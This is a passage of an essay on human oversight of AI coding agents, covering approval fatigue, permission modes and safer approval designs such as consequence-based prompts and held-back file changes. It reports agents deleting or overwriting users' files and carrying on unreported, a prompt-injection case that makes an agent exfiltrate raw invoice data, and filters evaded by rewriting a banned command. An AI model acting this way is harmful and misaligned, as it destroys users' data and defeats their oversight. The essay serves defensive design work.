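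Breaks would help only a little. If a developer split each 100-action session in two and came back fully refreshed, 83 dangerous actions would get through instead of 89.

Asking about fewer actions helps only if the person still sees enough of the dangerous ones. Suppose a filter sends the person 50 of the 100 actions in each session and lets the rest run. The person, who now never gets past the early part of a session, blocks 17% of the dangerous actions they see. To match the result of asking about everything, the filter has to send at least 65% of the dangerous actions. A filter that picked at random would send only 50% of them, so the person would block slightly fewer than if asked about everything.

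Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, found a larger benefit from asking less often, in a simulation based on 125 actions by coding agents. In one version, the simulated reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and becomes less reliable with each one after. Asking about every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while asking about 64% of the actions let through only 42%. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue and did not measure it in people. Anthropic's testers started at 17% rather than 100%, so they had less reliability to lose, and asking them less often could gain much less.

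### What developers approve in real work

Outside the test, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August announcement. An earlier Anthropic article gave 93%. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97, so neither figure proves that users are careless. But when "yes" is almost always the right answer, approving can become a habit. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to psychological research on two kinds of thinking. People make routine decisions quickly and automatically, and find it hard to switch to slow, careful reasoning in the middle of a task. If a dangerous prompt looks like the previous 50, users have no reason to switch.

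Wu and colleagues provide independent evidence that careful people also approve actions without checking them closely. They surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven types of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain secrets. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

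The 61% sounds worse than it is because it includes developers who were lax about only one of the seven types of request. For any single type, between 21% and 36% of all respondents often approved without close review. The share was lowest for secrets and other sensitive files, so developers evidently review some requests more closely than others. The respondents were also volunteers who reported their own behavior and decided for themselves what "close review" meant.

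Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show why, but it gives little reason to hope that warnings alone will make people read prompts.

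Reading more carefully would not always help either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. A better prompt can reduce this problem. In an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), people approved 55% of unsafe requests with a plain prompt but only 24% when the prompt explained the combined effect of the agent's steps.

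In 80 of the 290 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, so nobody was reviewing the actions. Some had done so to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have used bypass permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Asking before every action therefore tends to bring modes back. A developer who clicks "don't ask again" on Monday and has forgotten it by Thursday has an *A* larger than their *B*, which is the error the prompts were supposed to prevent.

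Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue. If a product offers to stop asking after the tenth "yes", a user could accept out of impatience and grant permanent permission.

### When people choose to be asked

Yan's simulated day of 18 actions, seven of them beyond the assigned task, shows how much the result depends on the requests.

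| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when a prompt appeared | Unrequested actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 18 | 40% | 60% |
| An AI reviewer, which forwarded doubtful actions to the participant | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| The participant, through four rules written beforehand | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

People who decided on every action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's test. They answered only 18 plain-language prompts, and more than a third involved questionable actions, so approving never became the obvious choice. The actions were also milder than those in Anthropic's test. For example, most participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travelers would welcome. The two percentages therefore measure different things, but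 the contrast suggests that people review better when requests are few, readable and often worth refusing.

Reducing the number of prompts did not help by itself. The AI reviewer cut the prompts from 18 to 10 and still forwarded all seven unrequested actions, but participants refused no more of those actions than they did without it. There were so few prompts to begin with that participants may not have been tired enough to benefit from the reduction.

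The people who wrote rules could have blocked actions in advance by choosing "never", but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked, they usually agreed. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133. For example, 17 of the 23 who saw a request to read private messages approved it, compared with 12 of the 34 who were deciding on every action.

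Yan can't explain why this group was more lenient. Participants who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, so those who did see them may have been more permissive to begin with. That can't be the whole explanation, because the group also blocked fewer actions in total, including those blocked by their rules. Yan also added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, although the original groups alone gave a similar result. Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision until the agent makes a specific and often reasonable-sounding request, though it may feel like setting a limit.

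### Confirming that the mode should go on

A train's vigilance device gives a signal, such as a light or a buzzer, when the driver has not responded or touched the controls for a set time. If the driver doesn't then press a button or pedal, the device applies the brakes. This is a good way to detect a driver who has collapsed, but a poor test of mode awareness, because the correct response is the same whatever the train is doing. A driver who has pressed the button thousands of times could do so out of habit, like the man in Norman's collection of slips who meant to stop for fish but drove straight home.

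Reminders in cars have the same weakness. The Ford driver in the San Antonio crash answered his hands-on-wheel reminders promptly, and his brief glances at the road satisfied the monitoring system. The car could check his hands and the direction of his eyes, but not whether he understood that a vehicle was stopped in his lane.

The Royal Majesty's officers also had a regular task that should have kept them aware of the mode. Every hour, they copied positions from a screen that also showed the positions were estimates. But they could copy the numbers correctly without knowing where the numbers came from. Pressing a button marked "continue" requires even less of an operator than copying coordinates does.

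Asking a user to confirm the mode works well when the user has gone home, because the agent can stop if nobody answers for 30 minutes. It is poor at correcting a wrong belief about the mode, since a user who is at the desk but busy can click "continue" and go on believing that the agent is only planning.

Designers could require a response that depends on the mode. When the user returns, the screen might list three actions, such as editing a file, deleting one and publishing the code, and the user would pick the ones that will run without approval. After a wrong answer, the agent would pause and the screen would show the correct permissions. This would take longer than pressing a button, and users would soon memorize the answer if it were always the same. The question would be most useful after an absence or a change of mode, when the old answer may be wrong. Claude Code's switch back to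 prompts after repeated blocks is well timed, because it interrupts the user only when something unusual has happened.

### Fewer, larger approvals

Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents. Users often reject a plan just to ask for a better one, whereas a harmless shell command rarely needs improving, so the gap doesn't measure how much more attention they give to plans. The 39% rate does show that people don't approve plans automatically, but we can't be confident that the same is true of single commands.

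Developers are also well placed to judge a plan. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of respondents said they intervened when an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A developer can spot a misunderstanding in a plan before the agent starts work, whereas each of the 50 commands that follow from it may look sensible on its own.

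Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out when a person should check an agent's work during a long task. They assumed that each step has some chance of being right and that one error spoils everything after it. If a 12-step image-editing task has a 91% chance of success at each step, the chance of finishing without an error is 0.91¹², or about 32%. A user who checks only at the end will usually have to find the first mistake, explain it and wait while the agent redoes the work. Checking every step avoids most of that but requires the user to stop 12 times.

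Their program works backwards from the end of the task. For each step the user might already have confirmed, it calculates the expected time for every possible next checkpoint and picks the quickest. For a 16-step task, it recommends checking almost every step if the agent is right 70% of the time or less, and only once, at the end, if the agent is right 99% of the time.

The researchers then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task once with the program's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. Checkpoints cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or about 14%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The reduction was about 29% when the error came early, but tasks took slightly longer with checkpoints when it came late. No participant in the main experiment confirmed every step. Zhou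 and colleagues only simulated very frequent checking, which took longer than their schedule. One participant in their pilot study said "I'd rather do it myself" about checking each step.

These results support using fewer checks to save time, but not necessarily to improve safety. The program assumes that a person notices every error at a checkpoint, but Anthropic's testers did not. Participants also knew to look for mistakes, since six of their seven trials contained one. An error in those trials meant repeating some work, whereas an agent may delete a file that nobody can restore. The program recommends fewer checks as agents become more accurate, even if the rare remaining error is a disaster. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

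Some products already ask users to approve larger pieces of work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how Devin, a coding agent, asks its user to review a plan first and the finished code changes later. These reviews suit developers' skills, but a command that leaks a password between them may leave no trace in either the plan or the code.

Approving a plan can also cause a mode error. In Claude Code, approval changes the permission mode, so a user who thinks they have approved ten steps may have allowed everything auto mode allows. A safer design would show on the approval screen what the agent may do from then on and which actions will still need a prompt, and would prompt only for the few actions that nobody can undo.

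Experienced users seem to be moving in this direction on their own. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic's data suggest that these users approve actions automatically more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting takes more initiative than answering a prompt, because the user has to notice the problem unasked. Relying on interruption also makes mode awareness more important, since a user who believes the agent is only planning has little reason to watch it.

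Asking before every action prevents mode errors in principle, but in practice it replaces many of them with inattention and leads many users to turn the questions off. Having people approve several actions at once is more promising, though nobody has shown that it helps them catch more dangerous actions. Anthropic could find out by repeating its test with half of the testers seeing the dangerous command in a permission prompt, as before, and the other half seeing it as one step in a ten-step plan.

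## Designs without modes, and modes that must be held on

Approval prompts leave the modes in place and rely on the operator to read each request. Some designers have instead tried to remove the modes, or to make a mode last only while the user physically holds it on. Both ideas come from text editing, where experiments support them, but they are harder to apply to an agent that works while its operator is away.

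### The case against modes

The programmer Larry Tesler spent much of the 1970s removing modes from text editors at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. In *A Personal History of Modeless Text Editing and Cut/Copy-Paste*, he blamed three features of command languages for most of the trouble: users had to give the command before choosing what it applied to, letter keys changed their meaning, and each mode had its own way to exit.

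The first and least obvious feature is that the user selects text before giving a command. In NLS, an influential editor of the time, a user deleted a word by typing "D" and "W", clicking on the word and confirming. After the "D", the system was in a mode in which it waited for the rest of the command. Tesler reversed the order, so the command could run at once and the editor never had to wait in a special state.

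Moving text took one long command in NLS. Tesler split it into two short ones, cut and paste, so the user could scroll, search or type in between. Gypsy, the editor he and Tim Mott finished in 1975, worked this way. In a 1981 comparison, experienced Gypsy users completed a set of tasks in two thirds of the time experienced NLS users needed. One of the researchers was a Xerox colleague, and the comparison measured speed rather than mode errors. It shows that removing modes doesn't have to slow experts down, though Gypsy also had fewer functions than the other editors.

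Tesler's design also depended on an undo command. A user who chose the wrong command saw the result immediately and could reverse it. He gave a similar answer to critics who worried that people would cut a passage, forget about it and lose it.

Jef Raskin argued that people stop thinking about actions they perform often, which is safe only if the same gesture always has the same effect. In *The Humane Interface*, he therefore wanted designers to remove modes, make every action reversible, and drop "Are you sure?" warnings, which people learn to dismiss without reading. Where a key needed a second meaning, he preferred a quasimode, his term for a mode that lasts only while the user holds it on. The shift key, for example, produces capitals just as caps lock does, but a typist can hardly forget about it while holding it down.

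### Experiments with pedals and sounds

Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992), in *The prevention of mode errors through sensory feedback*, tested whether holding a mode on helps. They simulated the text editor vi, with one mode for moving the cursor and another for typing. Participants had to find 75 words in capitals and insert "errorerror" after each. Every few seconds, a different computer beeped, and they had to turn to it and click on a number before returning to the text.

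Twelve vi experts and twelve novices did this in four ways. They switched modes either with keys or by holding down a foot pedal while typing, and the screen either stayed white or turned dark pink in typing mode.

Both the pedal and the pink screen reduced mode errors, but the pedal had a larger effect. It accounted for 11 to 16% of the variation in the number of errors, compared with 4 to 5% for the color. Participants also resumed editing faster after an interruption when they used the pedal, while the color made no difference. An entire screen turning pink is far more conspicuous than a line of status text, so the result suggests that a brighter mode indicator may not solve the problem.

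A second experiment tested whether the advantage came from holding the pedal or from using a foot. Fifteen vi experts used the keyboard, the held pedal, or a pedal pressed once to start typing and again to stop. They made significantly fewer errors with the held pedal than with either alternative. The other pedal was no better than the keyboard, unless the count includes the extra presses of the Escape key that experts make to be sure of the mode. Eleven of the 15 liked the held pedal best.

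This is good evidence for held modes in text editing, but it doesn't show why they work. Holding the pedal took continuous effort, but it also let participants feel which mode they were in by whether the pedal was down or up. Sellen and colleagues suggested separating the effects of effort and touch by having the machine apply pressure to the user's arm in one mode. The answer matters for agents because a machine can maintain a touch signal, like the vibration tested with pilots, for much longer than a person can hold a pedal.

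Sound can also signal the mode. According to Sellen and colleagues, Monk (1986) cut mode errors by a third by giving each keystroke a sound that depended on the current mode. Monk chose sound because people don't look at the screen all the time. But the sound comes with the keystroke, so the user hears it too late to prevent the first wrong key from taking effect. A continuous tone could warn the user before they press anything, but few people would want to listen to one all day.

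A coding agent could make a short sound whenever it changes a file without approval. A user who believed the agent was only planning would then hear the sound at the first unexpected edit, instead of having to notice that no prompt had appeared. Users would soon stop noticing sounds that played for every action, so the agent should stay silent when it only reads files.

### Permissions that stay the same in every session

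In a modeless agent, the need for approval would depend only on the kind of action, not on the session. The agent could always read a file without approval, for example, but would always need approval to delete one. No switch, default or colleague could change the set of actions that run without approval, *A*, so the operator would need to learn it only once.

The drawback of a design without modes is that people want different treatment for different work. A developer may care much less about what an agent deletes from a throwaway prototype than about the code for a live shop. If one strict rule covers both, the developer will get pointless approval prompts on the prototype and may turn prompts off altogether.

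Permissions could depend on the object as well as the action, so that deletions run without approval in the prototype's folder but require it in the shop's. Tesler's definition of a mode covered only states not tied to a particular object, so these permissions would not count as modes. The operator would have to know which folder the agent is working in, but a folder's name is easier to check than a session's history.

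It is also hard to tell from a command what kind of action it is. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the study of 290 reports of agents misusing files, found that 77 involved shell commands that escaped the limits on an agent's built-in tools. Filters that judged a command's text and not its effect contributed to 52 reports. If a filter bans the usual delete command, the agent can still delete the file with a line of Python. A reliable rule therefore has to protect the file itself, whichever program tries to change it. It also needs a safe default for anything it doesn't cover, which the rules in Yan's experiment lacked.

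Tesler's habit of selecting the object first suggests a narrower kind of permission. The operator could mark three files and tell the agent to delete them. The permission would cover only those files and expire once they were deleted, so the operator would have no lasting setting to forget. This suits small requests better than large ones, because nobody knows in advance which files an agent must change to fix a complicated bug.

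### Why an agent's mode is hard to hold

In a held mode, the operator might keep a key pressed to let the agent change a live system without approval. When the operator released the key, the agent would go back to asking first.

Participants in the pedal experiments held each mode for about as long as it takes to type ten letters, whereas an agent may work for eight hours. If the agent loses its extra permissions when the operator leaves, it will stop at the first action that needs them, perhaps five minutes later. A more comfortable pedal would not help, because a held mode requires someone to be present, which defeats the purpose of unattended work.

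A weaker version could end high autonomy when the operator's computer locks. This would protect someone who went to lunch without remembering that full access was on. It would do little for someone who forgot but stayed at the desk, because staying there takes no effort and doesn't remind them of the mode. The pedal that participants pressed once to switch modes was similar in this respect, and it worked no better than the keyboard.

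Letting go can also cause damage, because an agent that loses its permissions halfway through reorganizing a database may leave it unusable. When the operator lets go, the software should block new actions and either finish or reverse the current one. Timing could be a problem too. In the second pedal experiment, participants made 18 errors by typing slightly before or after moving the held pedal, compared with two for the other pedal. An agent can start a deletion in a fifth of a second, and a deletion may be harder to fix than a misplaced letter.

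Held modes are most promising for short, dangerous steps. An operator could leave the agent to work for hours under ordinary limits, then hold down a key for the two minutes it takes to publish a new version of a program. Publishing would have to wait until the operator was back, which is often what a careful team wants.

### Approval based on consequences

Three recent designs try to spare the operator from choosing a mode. The first is based on the combined effect of an agent's actions. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to check invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Malicious instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted and the file name looks normal, so the user sees no reason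 to refuse, even though sending the file would break the original instruction.

The approval prompt shows the user's instruction word for word, the exact file and recipient, and a statement that the agent built the file from raw invoice data. The user can open the recorded steps behind that statement. The prompt doesn't show whether the request breaks the rule, so the user still has to judge that.

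To test it, the researchers gave each of 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
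| The details, the user's instruction and a full log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Showing people more facts accounts for 22.5 of the 30.8 percentage points of improvement between the first row and the last. The benefit of organizing those facts is less certain. It was 7.9 points after statistical adjustment, but the data are compatible with anything from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point decline. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either the log or the new prompt.

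The better prompt also takes twice as long to answer as the plain one, so answering fifty would take about 28 minutes instead of 14. People may be less willing to spend that time in ordinary work, where far fewer than half of requests are unsafe.

The consequence statement comes from a separate program that records what the agent's tools do. When the agent writes a file, the program notes which sources the agent had read, so report.csv stays linked to the raw invoices. Before the agent sends anything, the program compares the file's origins with the user's instruction and classifies the action as allowed, a violation, or unknown if the records are incomplete.

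The program can also block violations and unknown cases by itself. The researchers tested this with two small AI models, each in 120 runs that included an attack. The number of runs in which the agent carried out an unsafe action fell from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. When the records had gaps, blocking the unknown cases reduced completion much more, to 76.7% of legitimate runs.

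The operator doesn't select a mode in this design, but the same action can have different outcomes depending on what happened earlier. The agent can send report.csv if the file contains totals, but not if it contains raw data. An operator who doesn't know how the agent built the file can't predict whether a request to send it will go through. They can still predict that the raw data won't leave, provided the program is right, though in a separate test the program classified seven of 120 violations as allowed. For many users, knowing that one outcome is blocked may be more useful than knowing whether each command will go through.

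### File changes that wait for acceptance

The second design lets the agent act first and asks the user afterwards. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents this design after analyzing its 290 reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 207 described real harm or a demonstrated attack. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the victims could not fully recover what they had lost. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. Like the complaints on Reddit, these reports can't show how often agents do lasting damage, but they show that users can't count on the agent to notice it.

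The YoloFS system sits between the agent and the computer's files. The agent can edit, delete and test as usual, but its changes go into a separate store, and the real files stay as they were until the user accepts the changes. After each command, YoloFS shows the agent which files changed and lets it return to an earlier state. Only the user can accept the final result.

The researchers gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a tool for tidying code that also deleted the documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in one. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the job. In one of these, a script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which Claude Code considered normal.

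In those three cases the real files were still intact, and a user could have rejected the changes. But a program answered the prompts in the experiment, not users, so the result shows that YoloFS preserves the chance to correct a mistake, but not that people would take it. The test projects had at most 41 lines of code, so a missing folder would have been easy to spot. In a separate speed test, one session ended with more than 100,000 files waiting for acceptance, too many for anyone to check by eye.

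YoloFS also reduced interruptions. On 112 simple tasks, such as copying or deleting a file, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and asked an average of 0.4 questions per task instead of 0.9. OpenAI's Codex, which worked in a restricted environment and asked to leave it when necessary, also averaged 0.4.

Nobody can undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS lets the user set a rule for a sensitive file or folder, such as "ask" or "read-only", that applies whichever command the agent uses. These rules resemble the permissions tied to objects described above. But when YoloFS asks for permission, the user can answer with a lasting rule, so *A* can still grow during a project without a change of mode.

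Holding changes back creates a new state that users can misjudge. Until the user accepts the changes, the agent works with the new files while the user's other programs read the old ones. A user who forgets this could run the old version and conclude that the agent's repair had failed. The opposite mistake would be worse. Someone used to YoloFS might let an agent run freely on a second computer that doesn't have it, believing they could still reject every change. The screen should therefore show whether changes are waiting for approval or taking effect immediately.

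### An agent that adjusts how much it asks

The third design changes the amount of oversight automatically. Amazon Science's *Designing AI agents that know when to step back* describes a prototype in which a second agent keeps estimating how complex and risky the task is and how comfortable the user seems. If the user is a beginner or the work involves sensitive data, the main agent explains more and asks for approval more often. The user may get a notice and can override the change. When confidence recovers or the task ends, the settings "quietly revert".

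In early tests, users' preferences differed sharply. One found the amount of communication tiring, while another liked suggestions about what to ask next. A third wanted to see the agent's plan before it started but found it annoying to approve everything. Amazon Science doesn't report how many people took part or how well they supervised the agent, so the tests show that one fixed setting won't please everyone, but not that the adaptive one is safer.

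Several participants did not notice the changes until the researchers pointed them out. Amazon Science takes this as a sign that a well-adjusted system feels seamless. For oversight it is a warning, because a user who doesn't notice a change in the number of approval prompts has missed an indirect mode change.

The switch back to less oversight is the dangerous change. A user who has just approved several steps involving customer data may expect the next one to need approval too, but it will run without a prompt if the monitoring agent has decided that the risk is over. Users can see extra prompts, so the designers could leave the switch to more oversight unannounced, but the agent should say clearly when it is about to stop asking.

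### Modes without names

All three designs face the same objection. If a classifier or a changing context decides what needs approval, the screen may show no mode for the operator to identify, but the operator still can't tell which actions the agent can now take without approval, which matters more than knowing the mode.

Sellen and colleagues made a similar point about Tesler's work, arguing that supposedly modeless computers such as the Macintosh still had modes. For example, typing could rename a file if the user had selected its icon, but otherwise it usually did nothing. They wrote that "modeless" often meant that the modes were easy to see and leave. Tesler conceded part of this. He accepted modes in drawing programs if entering one resembled picking up a brush and the user was almost certain to be looking at the indicator.

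Hidden context fails that test. It also closely fits Raskin's definition of a mode, because the user can't attend to the state that matters. By that standard, an agent with six labeled modes may be easier to supervise than one with a classifier and no labels, because the operator can at least look up a label, even if the labels are imperfect.

Defenders of these designs can reply that predictions matter less when mistakes take little work to fix. Suppose an agent makes ten edits that its operator didn't expect, and each would take two hours to repair later, for a total of 20 hours. If the edits wait for acceptance and the operator spots eight of them, repairs take four hours, plus the time spent reviewing. The operator's belief about what would run, *B*, was just as wrong, but it did much less harm.

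This is a strong reply for files. In the misuse reports with known details, 44% of the harm came from overwriting files and 39% from deleting them. A system like YoloFS could have held back both. The remaining 17% came from leaks of secrets, which no such system can reverse. YoloFS also has no control over the many other actions that take effect outside the computer's files.

| Action | Can the operator take it back? |
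|---|---|
| Edit or delete a file on the computer | Yes, until they accept the change |
| Change a live database | Only with a backup or the database's own undo function |
| Send code to a shared repository | Partly, because others may already have copied or run it |
| Pay a supplier | Only if the supplier or the bank cooperates |
| Restart a live server | No, customers have already lost their connection |
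| Send an email | No |
| Reveal a password | No, but they can replace the password |

One way to combine the ideas in the table is to let reversible actions run without approval and review them later, but always require approval for irreversible ones, whatever the classifier or the context indicates. The operator would have only one rule to remember, the same in every session. Designers could still use a classifier to block more actions, but never to let an irreversible one run without approval.

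The hard part is recognizing which actions are irreversible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of an agent that builds a program from its source code. This looks reversible because the user can delete the result. But if one of the program's components contains malicious code, the build can read the user's login key and send it to an attacker. YoloFS can stop this by asking the user when the build tries to open the key. An equivalent safeguard for email, payments or cloud servers would have to be built into each service or placed between it and the agent.
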